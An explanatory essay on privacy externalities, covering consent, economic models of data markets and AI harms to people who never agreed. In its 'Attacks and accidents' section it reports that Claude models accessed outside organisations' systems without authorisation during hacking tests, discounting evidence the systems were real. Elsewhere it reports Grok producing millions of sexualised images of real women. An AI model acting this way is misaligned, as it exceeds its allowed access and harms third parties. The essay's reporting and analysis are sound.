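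Mainz's principle also covers only information obtained legitimately, so it protects fewer companies than it first appears to. He concedes that it may not protect Facebook, which learned who knows whom partly by getting members to import their contacts without the contacts' consent. The messaging app in the dentist's case also got its users to import contacts this way.

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) report in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that the EU's Court of Justice has largely limited data protection law to whether a firm may process its input data. The law doesn't guarantee that the conclusions a firm draws from that data are accurate or that its reasoning is open to inspection.

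Even if the company does wrong, the person who disclosed the data may not. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, give the example of Peter, who learns from a DNA test that he is prone to heart disease and announces it online. His identical twin, Carl, had taken the same test years earlier and told nobody because the result applied to Peter too. Each brother appeals to his own right to privacy, Peter to talk about himself and Carl to keep his health private, and they can't both have their way.

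Munch and Mainz don't settle the twins' quarrel, but they deny that we can learn much from it about other disclosures. They argue that a duty is fair only if people can generally find out what it requires. Someone who shares a fact about herself usually can't know what the listener will infer, because that depends on what else the listener knows and how clever he is. In their example, Miles tells a friend that his brother has been behaving oddly, and takes care not to mention his brother's health. The friend happens to have been reading medical journals and works out what is wrong. It would be unfair to call Miles a wrongdoer for a mistake he couldn't have avoided. Genetics is an exception because nearly everyone knows that relatives share DNA.

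One objection is that people know, in a general way, that technology companies use their data to make predictions about others, even if they can't say which ones. Munch and Mainz reply that knowingly contributing to such a system may be wrong, but it is a different wrong from violating someone's privacy. Their argument also doesn't excuse the woman who uploads her address book. She is sharing the dentist's name and number, which she can see on her own screen, rather than facts about herself from which a stranger might deduce something.

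For most disclosures, though, they would not blame the individual user. They suggest instead that companies that routinely exploit what people reveal about one another may have special duties to the people they make predictions about. They also suggest that, because privacy dependencies resemble a negative externality, citizens may have a collective duty to one another to pass laws that limit the damage.

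## Would fully informed consent solve the problem?

Even if everyone read the terms, understood exactly what a company could infer from their data and were free to say no, one person's data would still reveal things about others. Economists have shown that well-informed people who freely sell their data can all end up worse off than if nobody had sold any.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) describes a market in which a platform offers each person money or a free service in exchange for her data. Each person knows what the platform would learn about her and how much she would mind, and she sells only if the offer makes up for it.

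### Two people and a platform

Their formulas can be illustrated with two people, Ana and Ben. The platform wants to predict one figure about each of them, such as how much they will spend on travel next year. Without data it can only guess the average, and the scale is set so that the expected squared error of that guess is 1. Each person's data is the true figure plus random noise. Leaked information about Ana is how much the platform's expected squared error falls, so 0 means it has learned nothing about her and 1 means it knows her figure exactly. If the platform has only Ana's data, the leaked information about her is 0.5.

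Suppose the correlation ρ between the two figures is 0.9, roughly that between the heights of identical twins. If only Ben shares his data, the information leaked about Ana is ρ²/2, or 0.405. If both share, it is 2/(4 − ρ²), or 0.627. Ana's own data therefore adds only 0.222 to what Ben's already reveals.

Each unit of leaked information is worth 1 to the platform and harms the person it describes by v, the value she places on her privacy. If v is 2 for both people, every leak does twice as much harm as good, so neither should sell any data. If Ana's and Ben's data revealed nothing about each other, neither would sell, because Ana, for example, would want at least 1 for data worth only 0.5 to the platform.

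The correlation between their data lowers the price Ana will accept. Once Ben sells, she loses 2 × 0.405 = 0.81 whether or not she sells, and selling adds only 2 × 0.222 = 0.444 to her loss. She will therefore sell for 0.444, and by the same reasoning so will Ben. In general, the price is v(2 − ρ²)²/(2(4 − ρ²)). The platform pays 0.89 for both sets of data, less than the 1 it would have to pay for Ana's alone if Ben kept his.

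| At a price of 0.444 | Ana | Ben | Platform | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ben sells | −0.81 | −0.56 | 0.46 | −0.91 |
| Both sell | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

Neither of them makes a mistake. Ana understands the offer and could refuse it. The price fully compensates her for the loss caused by her own decision, but not for the 0.81 she loses through Ben's sale, which didn't need her agreement. Her consent is valid for her own data, but she never consented to what Ben's data reveals about her.

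Ana's low price of 0.444 might also mislead an observer into concluding that she cares little about privacy, even though she would have wanted more than twice as much if Ben had kept his data. Low opt-out rates are similarly ambiguous, because some people may see no point in withholding what a company can already guess.

### Refusing together

The table also shows that if Ben refuses, Ana would lose 0.56 by selling, so she does better to refuse as well. Refusing together is therefore also an equilibrium at the same price, since neither can gain by changing course alone. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when several outcomes are possible at a given price, the one the platform prefers will happen.

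Without that favourable assumption, the platform would have to pay one person 1, enough to make her sell regardless of what the other did, and pay the other 0.444. The total of 1.44 exceeds the information's value of 1.25, so the platform would buy nothing in this example. But it could still profit from buying one person's data at any privacy value below 1.81, and purchases at privacy values above 1 do more harm than good. Harmful purchases are therefore still possible without the assumption, but only up to a privacy value of 1.81 instead of 2.82.

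A correlation of 0.9 is also very high. At 0.3, harmful sales between two people occur only if their privacy value lies between 1 and about 1.10, a range too narrow to worry about. Weak correlations add up, though. One person whose figure has a correlation of 0.3 with Ana's leaks 0.045 about her, while a hundred such people, whose figures also have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, together leak 0.28. Ana and Ben could agree by phone to refuse to sell, but a hundred strangers who resemble her would need some kind of organisation to do the same.

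### When closing the market would help

Many data sales in the model are harmless or useful. People always sell when they value their privacy at less than their data is worth to the platform, and usually they should. Problems arise when their data also describes someone who values privacy more.

Suppose Ben hardly minds losing privacy and has a privacy value of 0.5, while Ana has escaped a violent husband and has a value of 10. The platform buys Ben's data for 0.25 but finds Ana's too expensive. Ana refuses every offer and still loses 4.05, over four times what Ben's data is worth to the platform. Her position is much like that of the dentist whose patient uploads an address book.

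Acemoglu and colleagues give a condition under which shutting the market down would raise total welfare. The condition is that the harm people like Ana suffer from data that people like Ben will sell in any case is larger than the most anyone could gain from information about people like Ben.

One of their examples has two communities of ten people, with correlations of 0.05 within each community and 0.1 between people in different communities. If members of the first community value their privacy at 0.9, the condition holds once the second community values its privacy at more than about 2.25. The example is rather favourable to closing the market, because at 0.9 the first community's sales create almost no gain to offset the harm. If its members valued their privacy at 0.5, the second community's value would have to exceed about 7.

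Nobody has measured these values for real people, and market prices can't reveal them because the externality lowers those prices. The model therefore shows that a market with perfect consent can do net harm, not that any actual market does. The result still holds when the platform doesn't know how much each person values privacy, and when nobody knows exactly how similar people are.

Competition between platforms doesn't reliably keep them in check either, even though users can leave. Acemoglu and colleagues model two platforms competing for users who prefer to be where other people are. A user can avoid some leaks by joining the platform that people like her have not joined, which can raise the price of data. But this also splits the network, so everyone gets a poorer service, and in some cases the result is worse than a monopoly. However, if people gain enough from all being in one place,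 the threat that they will all leave together can support the best outcome, although bad outcomes remain possible. Acemoglu and colleagues consider taxes on data sales and a trusted mediator between users and the platform as remedies.

### Data that helps other people

Acemoglu and colleagues treat any information leaked about a person as a loss to her, which is often wrong. A driver who shares her phone's location warns the drivers behind her of a traffic jam. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2021) allows for both harm and benefit. In its model, a data company buys each shopper's rough idea of what a product is worth to her. The company can pass the pooled information back to shoppers as recommendations that help them choose, and sell it to the manufacturer, which can then charge them closer to the most they would pay.

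The company has to compensate each shopper only for what her own record does to her, not for its effect on other shoppers or for what their records reveal about her. With thousands of similar customers, a single record changes almost nothing, so its price falls towards zero while the value of the whole collection grows. Bergemann and colleagues think this helps explain why people give up data for trivial rewards, as the MIT students did for pizza. The explanation fits purchase histories better than a few friends' email addresses, which are hard to predict from other people's addresses.

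Shoppers do worst when their tastes are very similar and they already know what they like, because they learn nothing from one another while the manufacturer learns exactly what to charge. But if tastes differ and the same misleading advertisement has fooled everyone, the company may not find it profitable to pool the data, even though pooling would help each shopper see through the advertisement. A market in data can therefore produce too much sharing or too little.

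Removing names from the data doesn't solve the problem. When the company can't tell shoppers apart beforehand, it prefers to sell anonymous data, because the manufacturer then learns about the market as a whole and can't set a price for each person. That is better for shoppers than personal pricing, but as their number grows the company still captures the whole value of the information, even if it truthfully promises never to reveal who anyone is.

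Medical research is the clearest case of too little sharing. Most of the benefit goes to later patients, so too few people would agree if everyone decided purely in their own interest, even with a perfect consent form. Altruism leads some people to share anyway, but a strict rule that each person must opt in can still leave future patients worse off, and they have no say in the decision.

Some of these benefits do not depend on data about identifiable people. In *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) discusses Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's searches, as a positive externality of tracking, but points out that aggregated data could often provide the same benefits. Nor can such benefits be taken for granted, since Flu Trends badly overestimated the 2012–13 flu season and Google stopped publishing its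 estimates in 2015.

### A veto for the people affected

If a disclosure benefits some third parties and harms others, banning it would also eliminate the benefits. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, instead proposes giving each affected person a veto over how a company uses the data about her.

In Sun's main example, a retailer passes information about a customer to an insurer. Other people value the insurance policy at either 3 or 1, and the insurer can't tell which. The insurer quotes 3 to anyone it thinks has more than a one-in-three chance of valuing the policy at 3, and 1 to everyone else. Information about one customer shifts the insurer's estimates for people who resemble him, but a person's price changes only if the estimate for that person crosses one in three.

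The disclosure can change the price for women who have never dealt with the retailer. A woman whose estimated chance is 31% would normally get the low price. If the disclosure raises the estimate to 37.5%, the insurer quotes her 3, and she either pays more or goes without the policy. Another woman, whose estimate starts at 35%, would normally face the high price. If the disclosure lowers her estimate to just under 33%, she gets the policy for 1.

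Under Sun's rule, each woman decides in advance whether the insurer may use the retailer's information in setting her price. If she refuses, the insurer must quote what it would have quoted without that information. The first woman would veto and the second would agree. Counting both women and the insurer's profits from them, the total gain is 0.35 under free disclosure, 0 under a ban and 0.50 under the veto. A ban does as well as the veto only if the disclosure would help none of the people it affects.

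Unlike the usual kind, this consent comes from the person the data affects rather than the person who supplied it, and it governs a later use of the data, not the original disclosure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise argues that rules must apply to the inference, because controls on collection cannot address this sort of harm.

To exercise the veto, the first woman would have to know that a shop she had never used was sharing data that affected her, and whether the sharing would raise or lower her price. In Sun's model these facts are public. In reality the insurer may be the only one who can work them out, so she would depend on yet another notice.

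The insurer would also need a way to calculate her price without the data. It could keep a second pricing model built without the retailer's information, but it would need another for every other source people could veto. The law would have to compel the insurer to do this because, as Sun finds, it earns more by using the information even on customers whom the information harms. A regulator would then have to inspect its pricing, since a customer can't see the price she would otherwise have received.

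A veto also must not count against the person who uses it. In the model, the insurer learns nothing from a refusal, because the refusal follows from facts the insurer already has. Real insurers might treat a refusal as a warning sign, as they might when a driver declines a tracking device.

Sun's result also depends on the retailer not selling the data. If the retailer can sell it and enough people are affected, it does best by revealing everything. The harm here comes entirely from the insurer's power to set prices. With full competition between insurers, prices would not depend on what they believed about each customer, and the externality would disappear. The veto might therefore remedy unfair pricing, but it wouldn't help a woman whose family learns from an advertisement that she is pregnant.

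### What European refusals did to other people

*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) measured how some people's privacy choices affected others. It used data from a company that places adverts on most large travel sites, recognises visitors by their cookies and predicts whether they will buy. The study compared sites for five European countries with sites for the US, Canada and Russia between April and July 2018, before and after the GDPR took effect in May.

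The number of cookies the company saw on the European sites fell by about 12.5% relative to the others. This doesn't measure the share of people who refused tracking, because some sites had not yet complied with the law and a person who often deletes her cookies looks like several people.

The visitors who remained became easier to track. Before the change, about 6% of the cookies the company saw in a given week appeared again four weeks later. That share rose by about half a percentage point, a relative increase of roughly 8%.

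Aridor and colleagues offer two explanations. People may agree to tracking mainly on sites they use often, which leaves the regular visitors in the data. Or people who used to protect themselves by deleting cookies or using blockers may have switched to clicking "reject". With a blocker, the company sees a new ID at each visit, so one person looks like several people who each search once and never return. When that person opts out instead, these false visitors disappear and the remaining data is cleaner. The researchers found signs of both, with better evidence for the second. On one large site that had complied, the share of visitors who searched only once fell sharply.

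An example with five people who click on an advert shows the effect on advertisers. One of them uses a blocker and buys a ticket, but the advertiser can't connect the purchase to her click. Two of the other four also buy, so the advertiser sees two sales from five clicks, or 40%. If the woman with the blocker opts out, it sees two sales from four clicks, or 50%, although nobody has changed what they buy. Advertisers did raise their average bids for the remaining visitors, which offset part of the company's lost income. The overall fall in its revenue was not statistically significant.

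People who deleted their cookies had unintentionally made everyone else somewhat harder to track, and this stopped when the GDPR gave the cookie deleters better protection. This doesn't make the law a mistake, because the people who refused tracking were better protected and the change in tracking for the others was small. Whether that change hurt the others depends on how companies use the more accurate data. People might welcome more relevant adverts, but a seller could also use the data to charge each person more. The study covers one industry for about two months after the law took effect, so it can't show which effect came to dominate.

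### Bargaining among millions

Economists' standard answer to the claim that externalities require regulation is that the people involved can make a deal. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) starts from the observation that harm is reciprocal. Stopping a factory from blowing smoke over its neighbours harms the factory, so the question is which of the two should be allowed to harm the other. Likewise, a rule that protects the dentist's number deprives his patient of a convenient way to find her friends.

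Later economists drew the Coase theorem from his work. If everyone's rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the efficient outcome whoever starts with the right. This holds for Ana and Ben. Ben's sale would cost Ana 4.05, while the platform could offer him at most 0.905 for his data, so Ana can outbid it and pay him to keep the data private. If Ana had the right to forbid the sale, the platform could not afford to buy her permission. The data stays private in both cases, and the starting right decides only whether Ana has to pay for that, which matters to her.

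If millions of people were involved, Ana would have to find and pay everyone whose data describes her, since paying only a few would make little difference. Coase accepted that private bargaining fails among very many people, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) notes in discussing companies that replace workers with AI.

Getting everyone's consent can be difficult even when finding them costs nothing. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person's value for the outcome is private. They proved that, under mild conditions, the chance of reaching an efficient "yes" approaches zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everybody knows that "yes" is the efficient answer.

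Suppose a hospital wants to study the records of a million people, and the study is worth $7 per person. Half the people don't mind, and the other half would need $10 to agree. The average harm is $5, so the study should go ahead. But the hospital can't tell the two groups apart, and anyone can claim to need $10. In so large a group, nobody expects her own claim to stop the study, so exaggerating is tempting. To get everyone's consent, the hospital would have to offer each person $10, or $10 million in total for a study worth $7 million.

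Unanimous consent would block good uses of data along with bad ones. Sun's veto avoids this because a person's refusal changes only her own price and doesn't stop the disclosure.

Letting the company bargain with people one at a time creates the opposite problem. In *Contracting with Externalities*, Segal found that when one buyer makes deals with many people, the outcome is inefficient if each deal changes what the others would get by refusing. Ana is in this position because every sale by someone like her makes her own refusal worth less.

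Some writers expect AI to revive the Coasean idea. *The Coasean Singularity* predicts that people's AI agents could dramatically reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and making deals. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines that a family whose child has asthma could use an agent to charge diesel lorries for driving on their street. Each lorry's agent would pay or choose another route. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that millions of such deals could replace many blunt rules. An agent could presumably bargain over the dentist's phone number in the same way.

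Easier negotiation would remove one obstacle but might create others. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) warn in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* that many agents bargaining at once over creative works may never settle on a price. Easier negotiation also wouldn't help the hospital tell who is exaggerating. To deal with people who hold out for absurd sums, Krier proposes a bargaining club, whose members privately state the least they would accept and then make one joint offer. He thinks members would be honest for fear of killing the deal. That is plausible on a street with 50 houses, but much less so for a million patients, each of whom knows that her own figure hardly matters. A club could let most of its members bind the rest, but then the outvoted members would not have consented.

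He also suggests taxing people on the value they claim, so that exaggerating costs them money. Applied to privacy, this tax would be highest for those with the most to lose, such as Ana.

Krier accepts that bargaining can't begin until society has decided who holds which rights, and that the state must enforce the deals. He also excludes some harms from bargaining. A person who intends to release a dangerous pathogen won't negotiate with the people it might kill, and Krier relies on the state to prevent such risks.

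## Which AI harms fall on people who never agreed?

In the economists' example, Ana knows that Ben's sale will expose her, and she can offer him money to stop. People harmed by an AI system often learn about the system only afterwards, if at all. A stranger's glasses may have filmed them, or somebody may have asked a chatbot to undress their photo. Their old posts may have gone into a model's training data, or a model may judge them by what other people disclosed. In all these cases somebody else accepted the terms, if anyone did, and the same can be true for organisations when an AI system breaks into their computers.

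### Smart glasses

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera and microphones, and the wearer can ask an AI system about whatever is in view. The buyer agrees to Meta's terms, but the other people in view have not agreed to anything.

In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers reported that workers at Sama, a Kenyan outsourcing company that labelled data for Meta, had watched footage from Meta's glasses. Some of it showed people changing clothes or using the bathroom. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed in federal court in California the next month. The plaintiffs argued that Meta had advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors. For buyers, this is a complaint about defective consent that a plainer notice might have prevented.

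On 31 August the plaintiffs added people who had never worn the glasses. They argue that even bystanders who notice the glasses and agree to be filmed can't have agreed to contractors watching the footage, because Meta makes no effort to tell them this may happen. By mid-September more than 70 people were suing, according to The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026). Meta disputes the allegations, and the main public evidence for them is still what the Sama workers told the newspapers.

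The glasses give bystanders some notice through a small light that comes on during recording. Shanahan (2026), in *Welcome to the tech consent crisis*, points out that many people don't know what the light means and that others will miss it. A brighter light or a sound would help a woman in a café, who could object or move to another table. But it would tell her only that someone is filming, and on a full train she couldn't move away.

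A better notice to the wearer would protect some bystanders too. If Meta told buyers plainly that a stranger might watch their footage, most would presumably take the glasses off before undressing, and their partners and flatmates would benefit. This works only when the wearer and the bystander want the same thing. Shanahan also mentions Instagram accounts on which men post footage of themselves approaching women in public. A better notice would not protect those women, because the men already know that the glasses are recording.

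EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban, said it sold more than seven million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, so the number of people who have been in their view must be far larger. Only Meta could say how many of those people the glasses recorded and how much of the footage a contractor watched.

### AI notetakers

An AI notetaker is software that joins an online meeting, records it and writes a summary. Often only one participant has an account with the company that makes it. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, a Californian, sued the notetaking company Otter after its software recorded a call he was on, although he had no Otter account. His lawyers claim that Otter asks only the host for permission, if anyone, and uses the conversations to train its software. California law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

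Missing consent is easier to fix with AI meeting notetakers than almost anywhere else, because the people in a meeting are few and present. The software could ask each of them and wait for an answer. But some of that consent would not be freely given, since a job applicant is unlikely to object to the interviewer's notetaker. Asking everyone on the call also wouldn't protect people who aren't on it, such as a colleague whose illness comes up.

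Otter has said it has processed more than a billion meetings, but nobody has published a count of the participants who didn't know it was there or didn't want it.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which also owned the social network X when the episode began. X users can address Grok in a public thread, and it replies there. In December 2025 it gained the ability to edit photos, so a user could reply to a woman's picture and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result where she and everyone else could see it. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that an abuser previously had to find a suitable tool, upload a photo of the victim, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. Grok reduced these steps to one public request.

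For the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images Grok posted before and after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

The users who made these requests had accepted X's terms and understood what they were asking for, so no notice could have informed them better. Many of the women had also accepted X's terms and had posted the photos themselves, but agreeing to publish a photo does not mean agreeing to let strangers undress the person in it. One of them wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised picture of herself.

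Several groups studied the sexualized images Grok produced. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of Grok's images, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports its figures. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* examined an earlier batch for the research group AI Forensics. Fontana and colleagues began their study later, after X had restricted the feature.

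| Who measured | Dates | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec to 8 Jan | Images that were probably sexualised and showed women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec to 8 Jan | Images of anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
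| Bouchaud | 25 Dec to 1 Jan | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% of 20,000 |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb to 27 Mar | Conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied | 3% of 50,041 |

The January figures for sexualised images produced by Grok range from 1.8 million to 3 million, largely because the definitions differ. They classify images by appearance, so they don't show how many depicted real people who hadn't agreed. Some may have shown invented people, or users who had asked for a picture of themselves, as Musk did. The figures also don't show how many different women appeared in the images.

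The figure for children is much less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000 and estimated a total of about 23,000 over eleven days. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the difficulty of judging age from an altered picture adds more doubt.

Fontana and colleagues used a far stricter test, so the 3% in the last row does not mean that abuse fell by a factor of twenty. An open AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a person then checked every one and kept 1,526. In all but 57 of these, the user referred to the person in the picture as somebody else, which is the closest the researchers could get to establishing that she hadn't agreed. They also had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, possibly because X had removed them.

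About 81% of the people in the confirmed cases appeared to be women. The researchers' model classed just under a quarter as private individuals, but that share is unreliable because human checks found the model was right about people's roles only 52% of the time. Of the 839 users responsible, nine accounted for a fifth of the cases and 170 repeat users for more than half. Closing those accounts would have stopped much of the abuse, though most of the 839 had asked only once.

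X limited image-making to paying users on 8 January, and about a week later it announced that users could no longer ask Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok then mostly didn't respond to requests for pictures of people in bikinis but still produced ones of people in leotards, and the limits didn't cover Grok's own app or website. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the service.

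### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult without that person's consent, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. The crime covers computer-made images that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones, if the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. Consent must be "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary", and letting someone make the image or giving them a copy doesn't count as agreeing to its publication. Privacy policies routinely treat permission for one use as permission for another, but the Act rules that out for the images it covers.

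Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to report such images. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to take the image down, and it must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The woman must identify the image, sign the request and state in good faith that she did not consent. She doesn't need an account or a lawyer. Platforms must also explain the procedure in plain language. This kind of notice does help a third party, because she learns about a remedy without having to give anything up.

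The Act has a large gap when it comes to Grok. It takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law that covers nudity and explicit sexual acts, so the Act generally would not cover a realistic picture of a woman in a bikini she never wore. The duty also begins only when she finds the image, by which time thousands of people may have seen it.

Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit of X in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images and saw none removed in three weeks, while copyright complaints brought quick removals. The new duty sets a legal deadline for responding to a woman's complaint too. The FTC, which enforces it, sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains where to complain if a platform misses the deadline.

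Evidence on whether the Act works is thin. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked, from November 2024 to September 2025, three forums that host sexual deepfakes. The House of Representatives passed the bill in April 2025, and MrDeepfakes, one of the largest such sites, closed a week later. The study used other pornography on the same forums to estimate how much deepfake posting there would have been without these events. Deepfake posting did not fall on any of the forums, and it rose above the estimate on all three for a prolonged period. Some of the increase probably came from users of the closed site. The data end eight months before the removal duty took effect, so they show only that the threat of prosecution did not deter people from posting.

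Other lawmakers have targeted the tools that make the images instead of the images themselves. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a critic of Grok, thinks the ban is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. An EU ban took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed another rule, because X already had to assess the risks of its services every year. None of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and X had rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. The European Commission is still investigating.

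### Posts and photos in training data

Companies train AI models on enormous amounts of text and pictures, much of it from the public web. King and colleagues looked at the chats that users type into AI products, but the training data also includes material from people who have never used one.

Since May 2025, Meta has trained its models on public posts by adults in the EU, who can object to this use. Meta acknowledges that the posts can include people without accounts, for instance when they appear in someone's photo or are mentioned in a caption. The person who posted the photo accepted Meta's terms, but even a perfect notice would not have told her whether the other people in it would agree.

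Some AI training data was never meant to be public. In 2022 an artist known as Lapine found photographs of her face in LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion images that developers used to train image generators. Her doctor had taken them in 2013 to document her treatment, and the form she signed allowed him to use them only for her medical file. It is unclear how they reached the web. Her consent was specific, written and informed, but it had no effect on what happened to the pictures later. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found 170 photos of Brazilian children in the same collection after examining less than 0.0001% of it.

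A model can also reveal personal information from its training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to produce large amounts of text and examined 1,800 samples that seemed likely to contain copied text. They confirmed that 604 were copied word for word from the training data, and 16 of those contained the contact details of private individuals. Because the samples were chosen this way, the share is a poor guide to how often models copy text in ordinary use, and companies have since added defences.

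Mistakes about people may do more damage than leaks. In 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, that ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. Hood threatened to sue, and ChatGPT later refused to produce his name at all. Warning users that the chatbot makes mistakes probably helps someone like Hood a little, because they may check the story before believing it, but he still depends on strangers to do so.

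Researchers have good evidence that training data includes data from a vast number of non-users, but much weaker evidence that this harms them. For most people, having a few old forum posts among trillions of words probably makes no difference. The known cases of harm are ones that individuals happened to discover.

### Predictions about strangers

Guesses like Target's threaten what the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff calls "predictive privacy". On his account, a firm violates a person's predictive privacy if it uses data about many other people to predict sensitive information about her, against her will or without her knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect someone's wellbeing or freedom.

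The last condition brings Mühlhoff close to Mainz, who objects only to how a company uses a prediction based on legitimately obtained information. Mühlhoff counts the prediction itself as part of the violation, but only when somebody acts on it. Neither considers the prediction a violation if nobody uses it.

Social media posts can be used to predict illness. In 2019, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere published a study of 999 patients who had agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. The wording of the posts predicted all 21 categories of illness tested better than chance. For ten categories, including diabetes, it was a better predictor than age, sex and race.

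Suppose a company recruits 5,000 volunteers for a similar project and builds a model that predicts depression. The model flags 70% of people who have depression and 10% of those who don't. A lender then runs the model on the public posts of 100,000 people it has never dealt with, to decide whom to offer a cheap loan. If 10% of them have depression, the results are as follows.

| | Has depression | Doesn't | Total |
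|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so no offer | 7,000 | 9,000 | 16,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 81,000 | 84,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

The lender has discovered a private illness in 7,000 people and wrongly attributed it to 9,000 others. All 16,000 miss the loan without knowing it existed. Mühlhoff also objects to judging one person by a statistic. A flagged person has a 44% chance of being depressed, but the lender treats her as though it were certain.

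Only the 5,000 volunteers accepted any terms. If a better notice told them what lenders might do with the model and half of them withdrew, the company would still have 2,500 volunteers. Its model might get slightly worse, flagging 65% of people with depression and 11% of people without it. In that case, the model would expose 500 fewer people's depression but wrongly flag 900 more people, so the volunteers who withdrew on principle would have made things worse for some of the people they wanted to protect.

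Nobody knows how often decisions about people rely on predictions learned from others, because the people affected see no sign of it. FTC staff came closest to a count in January 2025, when they reported that a handful of firms selling personalised pricing tools had at least 250 business clients. Those tools also use each shopper's own behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how many clients rely on such predictions.

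### Attacks and accidents

Criminals who use an AI system to break into a hospital's computers knowingly violate the developer's terms, which they may have accepted but the hospital never saw. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and more cyberattacks.

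One company caught these cases on its own service. Developers have no record of attacks by people who run open models on their own machines, so a developer's list can't measure the total. In a 2025 assessment of the threat up to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of computer break-ins more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense. It expected AI mainly to improve existing techniques. The assessment is a forecast and doesn't count victims. Such warnings are useful to people at risk, who can act on them, but they don't involve asking for anyone's consent.

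In other cases nobody intended an attack on the victim. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth in September. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by discounting evidence that the systems were real and continuing with the task.

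These incidents involved no customer who could have read a notice. Anthropic and the partner that built the tests chose to run them, and the affected organisations learned of it when Anthropic notified them. Research ethics offers a closer parallel than privacy law does, in the volunteer who infects a stranger on the bus. In both cases, people can accept the risk only for themselves, and isolation protects everyone else. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

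The evidence on scale is better here than for any of the other harms, at least for one company. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed the fourth incident. It then searched 481 million and found no other case as serious. Anthropic ran these searches itself, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to its records and staff. Other developers have disclosed incidents, but without comparable searches no one can say how many have occurred.

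### When the user bears the harm

Many AI harms fall on the person who accepted the terms. A chatbot may give her bad medical advice, or she may come to rely on it so much that she stops checking its answers. Smart glasses can also harm their owner. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* describes a man who alleges that his own pair recorded his conversations although he hadn't said the words that are supposed to start a recording.

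Notices are useful in these cases because the person who reads the warning is the one who benefits from heeding it. They seem to work best at the moment of use. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Participants didn't have to find a link or read 3,000 words, which may be why this notice did better than a privacy policy.

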